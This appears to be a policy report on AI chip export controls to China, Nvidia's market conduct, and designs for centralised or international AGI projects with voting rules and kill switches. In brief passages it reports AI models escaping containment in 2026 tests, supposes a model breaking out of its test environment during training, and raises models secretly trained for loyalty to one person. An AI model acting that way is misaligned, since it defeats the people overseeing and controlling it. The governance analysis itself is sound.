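In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 and that the government would take 25%. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Under a January 2026 rule, officials would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: a US laboratory had to test the chips, Chinese buyers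 had to screen their customers, and sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in America.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested for Chinese companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. None had arrived by May, and in July an official said very few had shipped.

Much of the delay came from China. In January 2026 Chinese officials limited H200 purchases to special cases such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026). PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) reported in March that they had approved imports. But in November about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia announced on 17 November that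 it had stopped shipping H200s, without explaining why.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in another country. On 16 November, the Commerce Department released a rule meant to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A data centre that already has the chips also needs permission before it starts serving such a customer.

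The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At their peak 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about two years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that triggered notification under Biden's 2023 order. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use.

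The rule adds up the chips in one data centre, or in several linked ones that share work. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without triggering it. The company could use them to answer chatbot questions or run small experiments, but it would have to link them to train one large model across all of them.

Exporters now need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Exporters already needed licences for about 40 other countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

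### What did the controls achieve?

The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. The controls have clearly limited what China could buy. Chinese companies owned only about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. They would probably have owned less than American companies anyway, because American hyperscalers spend so much, but they wanted far more than they had. The 3.4 million H200s they requested would have more than quadrupled their compute, since an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100.

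Companies may have requested more chips than they would have bought, hoping to get some. BGR reports that they had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion. Even that many would have tripled their compute.

The shortage after December 2025 is harder to attribute to one government. The United States had approved about a quarter of the requested chips, but Chinese officials kept out many of those. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

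Smuggling and foreign data centres have weakened the controls. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with sending about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. The trial is due in March 2027. Chinese companies were to pay roughly $27,000 for each H200. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 90,000 chips, though the real number was probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

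Legal purchases abroad may have been larger. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to July 2026. Yet Nvidia said in August that its sales to data centres in China were close to zero. Some of the $7.9 billion was probably for gaming and other products, but some may have paid for AI chips in other countries.

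The controls' effect on China's ability to make chips is less clear. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them a failure in May 2025, saying they had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reports his claim that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years. The OECD similarly puts Nvidia's share at 54% in 2025, with Huawei at 28%. But Huang had billions of dollars in sales at stake. The Chinese government was also promoting domestic chips long before 2022, so Nvidia would probably have lost some of its share even without the controls.

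Huawei may still be unable to make enough chips, even with a larger share of the Chinese market. John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman who wants stricter controls, estimated that Huawei's manufacturer would produce only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while American companies would deploy over 14 million AI chips. But he assumed that production had not grown since 2024, and Chinese chipmakers reportedly planned to triple their output in 2026.

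Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of ASML's best machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argued that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them and discourage it from developing its own. China's import limits in 2026 count against that argument, because officials turned away American chips to favour domestic ones.

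Chinese models are much closer in capability to American ones than the difference in compute would suggest. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates are only about four months behind the best closed ones. These companies can copy some of what larger companies discover, and they use smuggled and rented chips. An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 60% of leading Chinese models depended on Nvidia hardware.

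The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened. The controls may also matter more for other uses of compute. A company with few chips can train one good model by concentrating them on it, but may still be unable to run many experiments or serve as many users as an American rival.

### Who decided, and who could object?

US law lets the Commerce Department allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But other parts of the government often made the decisions. Trump himself announced the H200 sales after an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. The Commerce Department issued the November 2026 rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and helped write it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department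 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The public learned little about individual decisions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the H200 licensing records on 19 November 2026, six months after the last approvals they cover. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, had received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total.

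*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes another case that journalists brought to light. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. *The New York Times* found no evidence that Nvidia had influenced the outcome, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, less than a month after the newspaper's first report on the company's links to Huang.

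Members of Congress can demand reasons for export control decisions. Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, both Democrats, used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to ask the department why it was allowing H200 sales. But the act also exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review and from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The November rule took effect three days after the department released it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

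The rules also changed faster than companies could plan for. American policy on the H20 changed in April, July and August of 2025. The government did not formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, 18 months after officials promised not to enforce it. Until then, exporters had to rely on that promise.

Other countries had no vote and no formal appeal, although protests sometimes worked. Biden's rule sorted more than 100 countries into tiers, and many of them objected. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes the European Commission's complaint that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Chip companies also objected, and the Trump administration, which rescinded the rule, was already sympathetic to them.

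Countries without such allies have less influence. Chip designers in Israel cannot qualify for the easier treatment that the November rule gives designers in some other countries, so they face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce secretary may also add countries to the licensing list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The secretary need not consult the countries concerned.

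Congress may soon take back some control. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in changes to export rules. The Chip Security Act would require ways to track exported chips. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, and direct the administration to impose the controls itself if negotiations failed.

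### Security for sale?

The payments make it harder to know why the government approved a sale. A 25% payment doesn't make a chip safer if it would help the Chinese military, and there is no security reason to restrict a harmless chip. Moolenaar warned that the H20 deal would give the government an incentive to grant licences, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). The White House replied that it could raise revenue and protect national security at the same time.

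The H20 deal also raised constitutional doubts, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. This is probably why the government collected its 25% charge on the H200 as an import tariff, which required the chips to travel from Taiwan to the United States before going on to China.

Money was apparently not the only consideration in licensing, since approving the other 2.5 million chips, at $27,000 each, would have allowed the government to collect up to $17 billion more. The payments may still have influenced the decision to allow any sales at all. To avoid this suspicion, a government could set the security test first, publish it, and have officials who gain nothing from the revenue apply it.

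### How Nvidia rations its chips

Export controls limit which customers Nvidia may serve, and Nvidia decides which of the permitted customers get chips first. A company that cannot meet demand can raise its prices until enough customers drop out, or it can ration its supply. Rationing gives it much more discretion. Suppose two rival developers each order 75,000 chips and Nvidia has only 100,000. An even split would give each developer 50,000. If Nvidia filled one order, the other developer would get 25,000, a third as many as its rival.

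Nvidia has reasons to favour some customers. It backs both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it wants customers to buy its other products along with its chips. US officials have explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the startup Groq, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A customer that gets fewer chips than it ordered can complain to competition authorities, but has no general right to an explanation.

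Scarcity also protects Nvidia from the cost of export controls. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

Nvidia has resisted public rules about which customers should get chips first. In 2025 it led the lobbying against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Chinese customers could. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the best chips should go to American companies.

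Nvidia has also begun to police its customers. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track where their chips are. This could make smuggling easier to detect, but Nvidia wrote the requirement itself, and a small cloud company that objects may have no other supplier.

### The competition investigations

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. It is examining the company's acquisitions, investments and sales practices, and whether Nvidia has pressured customers. Officials are also asking whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would give it control over an important platform for distributing AI models. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. An investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, and as of early December 2026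 the department was not known to have sued Nvidia over any of these matters.

The president's relationship with Nvidia could undermine confidence in the result. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia shares. When Huang resigned on 12 November over a personal scandal connected to Megaspeed, Trump lobbied the board to bring him back, and it did so 11 days later. NDTV found no indication that Trump was involved in the competition investigation. But the Justice Department answers to him, as does the Commerce Department, which decides where Nvidia may sell its chips.

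China also has power over Nvidia through competition law. The company needed Chinese approval for its $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim that Nvidia agreed in return to keep critical technology outside the United States. If the claim is true, Chinese competition officials gained a lasting say over where an American company keeps its technology, in a deal American voters knew nothing about.

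## Should advanced AI be built in one shared project?

Some researchers have considered having a single organisation develop the most advanced AI while everyone else stops trying. They usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do essentially all economically useful cognitive work, although authors set different thresholds. This would centralise control more drastically than export controls, which let one government restrict chips it does not own. A single project would have no domestic rival to race against and fewer sites to guard, but nobody of comparable skill would be watching it.

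### One Western project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares the two arrangements by their effects on racing, theft and the concentration of power. Its publisher, Forethought, is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very powerful AI.

Merging would end most racing between Western companies. Hadshar and Davidson think the gain is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can compete with each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Rivalry can also make companies safer, because it gives them reason to look for faults in competitors' models and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. The events of 2026 give this argument limited support, since OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise about outside evaluators but no company is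 known to have copied a rival's pause.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead, which would give the project more time to stop for safety work. According to Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, the five leading American developers together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI, the largest of them. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A large government project would also probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause just as the project pulled ahead.

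A model's weights are files, so anyone who steals a copy can run the model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and a government would probably help protect it. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies would attack it earlier and harder. If it grew larger than all the separate projects combined, it might also have more staff and buildings to protect than they did. Hadshar and Davidson expect that the US government could secure several projects, or make them secure themselves, though they say they are not experts on this.

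One critic replied online that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who can leak secrets or spy. If five projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 41%. A single project would be safer even if it attracted enough extra attacks to triple its risk to 30%. This argument is strongest when the projects are equally advanced, since a thief gains less from a careless company that is a year behind. A government could therefore demand the strictest security only from the companies with the best models. It is uncertain whether they would meet that standard. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to contain their models during tests in 2026, and although containment is a different problem from theft, these failures suggest that good security is hard to achieve.

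The strongest objection to merging is that it concentrates power. A lone project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside it would become relatively weaker. It would probably work more closely with the White House than five companies could, because the president's time is limited. Hadshar and Davidson worry that this would make a coup easier. Someone inside could secretly train the models to be loyal to one person, and few outsiders could detect it.

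Lawmakers could limit these dangers by having many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or by banning the project from lobbying politicians and investing in the media. But a monopoly does not have to sell good products to survive, as a company with competitors does, so it would sell them only as long as its rules required it. Nobody has shown convincingly what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

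### The case for merging anyway

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they consider the question very uncertain. They think that whether either arrangement is done well matters more than the number of projects. They say they could be wrong if regulators fail to control racing, if China is unable to speed up much, or if somebody invents much better safeguards for a single project.

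The disagreement depends partly on how likely people think humans are to lose control of AI. Suppose merging projects would cut that risk by a quarter but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the risk of losing control is 8%, merging cuts it by only two points and does more harm than good. If the risk is 40%, merging cuts it by ten points and does more good than harm. The online critic thought either danger could be greater. Hadshar and Davidson, who put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%, doubt that loss of control outweighs abuse of power, but have not modelled it. They also doubt that merging would reduce the risk of losing control by much, since it might intensify the race with China. Someone who favours merging therefore has to believe both that the risk is high and that merging would lower it.

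Another argument for planning a single project is that rising training costs will lead to one anyway. Hadshar and Davidson reply that higher costs mean fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make a profit. The leading project might still pull far ahead once its models automate AI research. To prevent this, a government could require the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

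Governments could also build checks into a national project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should have one, but proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress over new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff who disagreed with the leadership could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case. The paper also proposes a channel for urgent warnings, modelled on one the US government set up for intelligence in 1959. In its first year, the intelligence channel cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

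In the example of a model that starts breaking out of its test environment a week into training, a channel that fast could determine whether the run is stopped in time. These measures would be more useful against carelessness than against a president who wanted to misuse the project, because a board can refuse permission for a training run but depends on the executive to obey.

### Intelsat's voting rules

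Several governments could share control, which would avoid relying on one government to restrain itself. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher there, and Hadshar cite Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global system of communications satellites.

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone. It chose to share one because it wanted to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union by serving poor countries as well as rich ones, and to prevent a private monopoly by AT&T, which planned to serve mainly rich countries. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Members put in capital and paid for the service, and in return received satellite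 links, a share of the profits and access to the technology. COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

Each member's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the negotiators estimated from its long-distance telephone calls. This gave the United States 60.1%, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans also needed some European support. If the members could not agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

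The Americans also protected their majority. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and the US share could never fall below 50.5%. (Taking 17% off 60.1% would leave 49.9%, so the true starting figure was probably nearer 61%.)

American control weakened because the interim agreements obliged the United States to negotiate permanent ones. It had accepted this to get a quick deal, because it wanted to make the early technical choices itself, especially the choice of satellites that stay over one point on the Earth, and it expected its technological lead to shrink later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US share at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and made it easier for groups of countries to set up regional systems. Competition from those systems and from fibre-optic cables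 later eroded Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

A country that expects AGI to make it much stronger may have no reason to accept limits on its power, unlike one that expects to lose its lead. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise this difficulty, and add that AGI matters far more to militaries than Intelsat's satellites did, since most militaries built separate satellites for secret work. But allies have more leverage now than in 1964, because the United States depends on foreign companies for lithography machines and advanced chips, whereas no ally then had satellite technology that it needed. They will lose that leverage once the United States can make the chips itself or has bought enough of them.

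### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why it might matter which governments share control. If AI systems can do AI research, each generation might quickly build a better one, in a process called an intelligence explosion. The first project to reach that point could gain enough of an advantage to become, in effect, a world government. The likelihood depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and whether it happens inside one organisation. If several governments ran the project and one became authoritarian, the others could resist it.

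The same paper argues for fixed, weighted votes. If votes depended on population, a country could seize control by creating millions of digital citizens. If every country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

MacAskill turned these ideas into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise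 be.

| Who holds the equity | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country is in good standing if it has not attacked the members and has not tried to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. It would receive profits, access to some models and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The members would shut all other countries out of AI-related trade. China and Taiwan could both join as ordinary members, but MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Taiwan would therefore have little say in running the project, even though the project would depend on Taiwan's TSMC for nearly all its chips.

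Votes are proportional to equity, so the United States, with 52%, could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Together the founders hold 67%, just over the 66.7% required. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one of them refused, the rest would have 65.1% and would need votes from non-founders. The United States could block any major decision, because the others together have 48%.

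To reach two-thirds, the United States would need another 14.7 points, about 31% of the 48 that others hold. Intelsat's 12.5 points were also about 31% of the votes outside the United States. The requirement for six founders protects the smaller allies much more than the two-thirds threshold does. Any four of them could stop a major decision, even if they held only a few per cent of the votes. Without that requirement, the United States could outvote all eight with the help of a few rich countries that had bought 14.7 of the 23 points for sale.

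### Votes in the draft treaty

The draft treaty attached to MacAskill's plan omits the requirement for six founders. It requires only two-thirds of the "vote share". Companies and individuals get no votes for the equity they buy, but the treaty doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total, which could decide who controls the project.

Suppose companies buy the whole 23%. If their non-voting shares still count toward the total, a major decision needs 66.7 of the remaining 77 percentage points, so the eight smaller founders could block it with their 15. If the companies' shares are excluded from the total, the United States has 52/77, or 67.5%, of the votes and can decide everything alone, including amendments to the treaty.

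The 10% for countries in good standing raises the same problem. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries in good standing that have not joined may have no votes either. In the extreme case, only the founders have joined and only they have votes.

| How to count the votes if companies buy the full 23% | US share | Extra points the US needs for a major decision |
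|---|---|---|
| Companies' shares stay in the total | 52% | 14.7 |
| Companies' shares drop out | 67.5% | None |
| Companies' shares and the 10% both drop out | 77.6% | None |

The United States, with 52 points, would hold two-thirds of the vote if the total voting shares fell to 78 points. If only the companies' shares drop out, other countries could prevent this by buying slightly more than one of the 23 points. If the 10% drops out as well, they would need to buy more than 11. If unsold shares did not count, the founders would have the same problem on the first day, before anybody had bought any. The drafters could solve it by counting all equity in the total and restoring the requirement for six founders.

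Even a corrected treaty would leave the United States with a lot of freedom. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The list of major decisions does not include starting or stopping a training run. A scaling policy, which also needs two-thirds of the votes, could set rules for when a run must stop, but if those rules did not cover a particular danger, the American majority could keep the run going.

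### Kill switches and divided weights

Voting rules do little if the host country can ignore them. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's compute would be in the United States, and the American government might seize it after the project had built AGI. To guard against this, he suggests giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres, and encrypting the model's weights so that only six founders together could unlock them.

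Shamir's secret sharing is one way to do the second. Suppose the key to the weights is the number 7. A computer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each country one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13), (3, 16) and so on. Any two countries can draw the line and read off the 7. A country with one point learns nothing, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, so that even the size of a point gives nothing away.)

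This protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the model, and the US government could try to take a working copy from any American site running it. Chips that decrypt data only inside a sealed processor would make this harder, but the government would have the chips and could keep trying to break their protection.

The kill switches have a similar weakness, since soldiers who controlled a data centre could cut the cable that carries the shutdown signal. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a better version, in which the data centre shuts down unless it regularly receives signed messages from enough countries, so cutting the cable would stop the machines. The host could still try to rebuild the hardware without the switch.

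The number of countries needed to stop the machines also matters. If any of nine founders could do it alone, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 37%. If the machines kept running as long as six of the nine sent messages, four would have to make the mistake at the same time, and the chance would be below one in a thousand. But stopping a real American takeover would also require four countries to act together while the United States was putting pressure on each of them.

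Neither safeguard covers compute outside the project. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a government with a stolen copy of the weights could run them in those companies' data centres even after the allies had switched off their own. The safeguards would probably work best as a deterrent before AGI exists, while the United States still needs its allies' machines and money. Once AGI exists, they might only delay a determined government.

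In the notes to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a repost of the plan, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. As a milder alternative, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight allies could destroy only 15/67, or 22%, of the chips. He has also become more hesitant about an international project since he first drafted the plan. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild, and that commercial incentives would lead companies to solve the problem of keeping AI under control. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* describes Forethought's multilateral design mainly as safer than a project run by the United States alone, and not necessarily as the ideal.

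### A CERN for AI

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is a more familiar model. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. People who want a "CERN for AI" may mean a laboratory that only studies safety or one that builds AGI. A safety laboratory would need no monopoly and would threaten nobody, but the companies could ignore its findings and keep racing. A laboratory that built AGI would face many of the same problems as MacAskill's project.

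Bostrom thinks an international laboratory that built AGI would be fairer to the world, and more acceptable to other great powers, than an American government project. But it would need a huge amount of public money, and it might be too slow to compete with companies. Security would be especially hard because the laboratory would have to stop staff from many countries from taking secrets home. CERN's staff is just as international, but its scientists can publish what they find because doing so does no harm in particle physics. And unless governments also banned other projects, the laboratory would just be one more competitor.

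### A worldwide monopoly

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban all other advanced AI development but still allow narrower AI systems. They would jointly support a highly secure, safety-focused project and share the benefits fairly. Hausenloy and his colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to this and how they would enforce it.

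If it worked, MAGIC would do more than any other design to stop racing. The objection about power also applies most strongly to it, because no outsider would have the technical ability to check the consortium's claims. Oversight would depend entirely on the members checking one another. That might work if the United States and China both belonged and distrusted each other enough to inspect everything, but the same distrust would make it hard for them to join.

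### Open investment

Bostrom prefers to build on company law. In his "open global investment" model, one or more AGI companies sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals of the United States. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to nationalise them. Foreign investors would share in the profits and get votes, and rich and powerful people everywhere would have a personal reason to protect the companies' independence. Bostrom describes the existing industry as an imperfect version of this model and says he is not strongly convinced of it.

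The model could apply to five competing companies or to a single "AGI Corp" that had bought the others with the government's help, so it does not determine how many projects there should be. If there were several companies, the model would do little to stop racing, except that a foreign power with shares in the leading company might feel less need to beat it.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to show that his model is fairer than an American government project. The coefficient runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans controlled a national project equally and nobody else had any control, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. Share ownership is slightly less unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The comparison is a useful reminder that a project run by one democracy excludes almost 96% of humanity.

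But a group could own most of the shares and still have little control. Bostrom illustrates his model with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but founders and governments would have a strong incentive to keep the high-vote shares for themselves. People with no savings could take part only if a government, charity or pension fund bought shares for them.

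In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for a small group of people the reader thought had made the world more dangerous. *AGI and World Government* raises the more general problem that nobody designed or tested corporate governance to control political power, and a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence might simply ignore the shareholders. Bostrom answers that the host government would still regulate the company. But if that regulation works, it provides much of the protection, and it could do so whoever owned the shares.

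### Speed, brittleness and participation

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of international organisations to judge when it helps to put an issue under one institution. They wrote about regulators, but most of their criteria also apply to laboratories. A central institution has more political power, costs less to take part in, and can coordinate policy more easily. But it is slower to set up and more brittle, meaning it may fall under the influence of special interests or fail to adapt. It also faces a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership.

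The designs compare roughly as follows:

| Design | Speed | Brittleness | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government project | Fast if the president and Congress agree | One careless or captured body could ruin everything | One country |
| Intelsat-style project | Perhaps two years, if few countries negotiate | One project, but with vetoes and a date for renegotiation | Nine founders, plus countries that buy in |
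| CERN-like laboratory | Slow | Companies could continue if it failed | Potentially many countries |
| MAGIC | Slowest, because it needs a worldwide ban | Nothing to fall back on | Needs every country that could build advanced AI |
| Open investment | Could start at once | Familiar law, but the host government can change it | Anyone with money to invest |

How quickly countries reach an agreement depends heavily on how many of them are negotiating. It took 19 countries eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in talks that began in 1986. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The interim Intelsat agreements took two years, with the European countries negotiating as a bloc. If AGI arrives within a few years, only the open investment model or a treaty among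 a handful of countries is likely to be ready in time.

Negotiations are faster with fewer countries, but they leave more people out. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's population and would hold 67% of the equity. If the smaller founders had equal shares, New Zealand would get about 1.9%, while Nigeria, with over forty times as many people, would get about 0.2% without paying for it. MacAskill admits this is unjust to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only way to get any international control.

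Cihon and colleagues cite the Paris Agreement as an example of the opposite choice. Its negotiators weakened the legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. A project with a monopoly on AGI cannot make that compromise, because it would have no monopoly if China could join and still train its own frontier models. If the project required China to stop, China would probably stay out and keep training.

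Brittleness is a greater danger for a project than for a regulator. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and that a very public failure could discredit later attempts at cooperation. They suggest renegotiation dates and expiry clauses to keep an institution adaptable. MacAskill's draft treaty includes such a provision, requiring members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But five years after AGI may be too late if the project is already powerful enough to do without an agreement.

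Cihon and colleagues also discuss forum shopping, in which a government that dislikes one institution turns to another. Powerful countries, above all the United States, do this most successfully. If the American government lost a vote on deploying a model in an Intelsat-style project, it could ask an American company to build a similar one, unless the ban on outside training held. Forum shopping can also help when an institution is stuck. Campaigners against landmines got their treaty by leaving one set of talks for another. If there were only one AGI project and it was careless, its researchers would have no comparable alternative.

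Policy coordination is the best reason for having some kind of central body. For years the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that warm the climate, because no institution was responsible for both problems. A shared AGI project could prevent similar conflicts in AI policy, but it would have a conflict of interest. Its members would profit from selling its models and also decide which outsiders were in good standing, so they could call a competitor unsafe to protect their income. A regulator that trained no models would not have this motive.

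Hadshar and Davidson suggest two arrangements that lie between one project and several. A central project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share nearly state-of-the-art models with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep training models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. The second is easier to undo. If the approving body failed, governments could still merge the companies, but splitting a failed merged project back into independent companies would be much harder.

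## Can control be spread through public compute and competition law?

Governments can try to spread control over compute instead of merging developers, either by building capacity outside the dominant companies or by limiting what those companies do with theirs. Public compute has so far been much too small to change who can train a frontier model. Competition law could do more, but no government has yet forced a company to separate its AI laboratory from its cloud.

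### Public compute in America, Europe and Britain

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot in January 2024. The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

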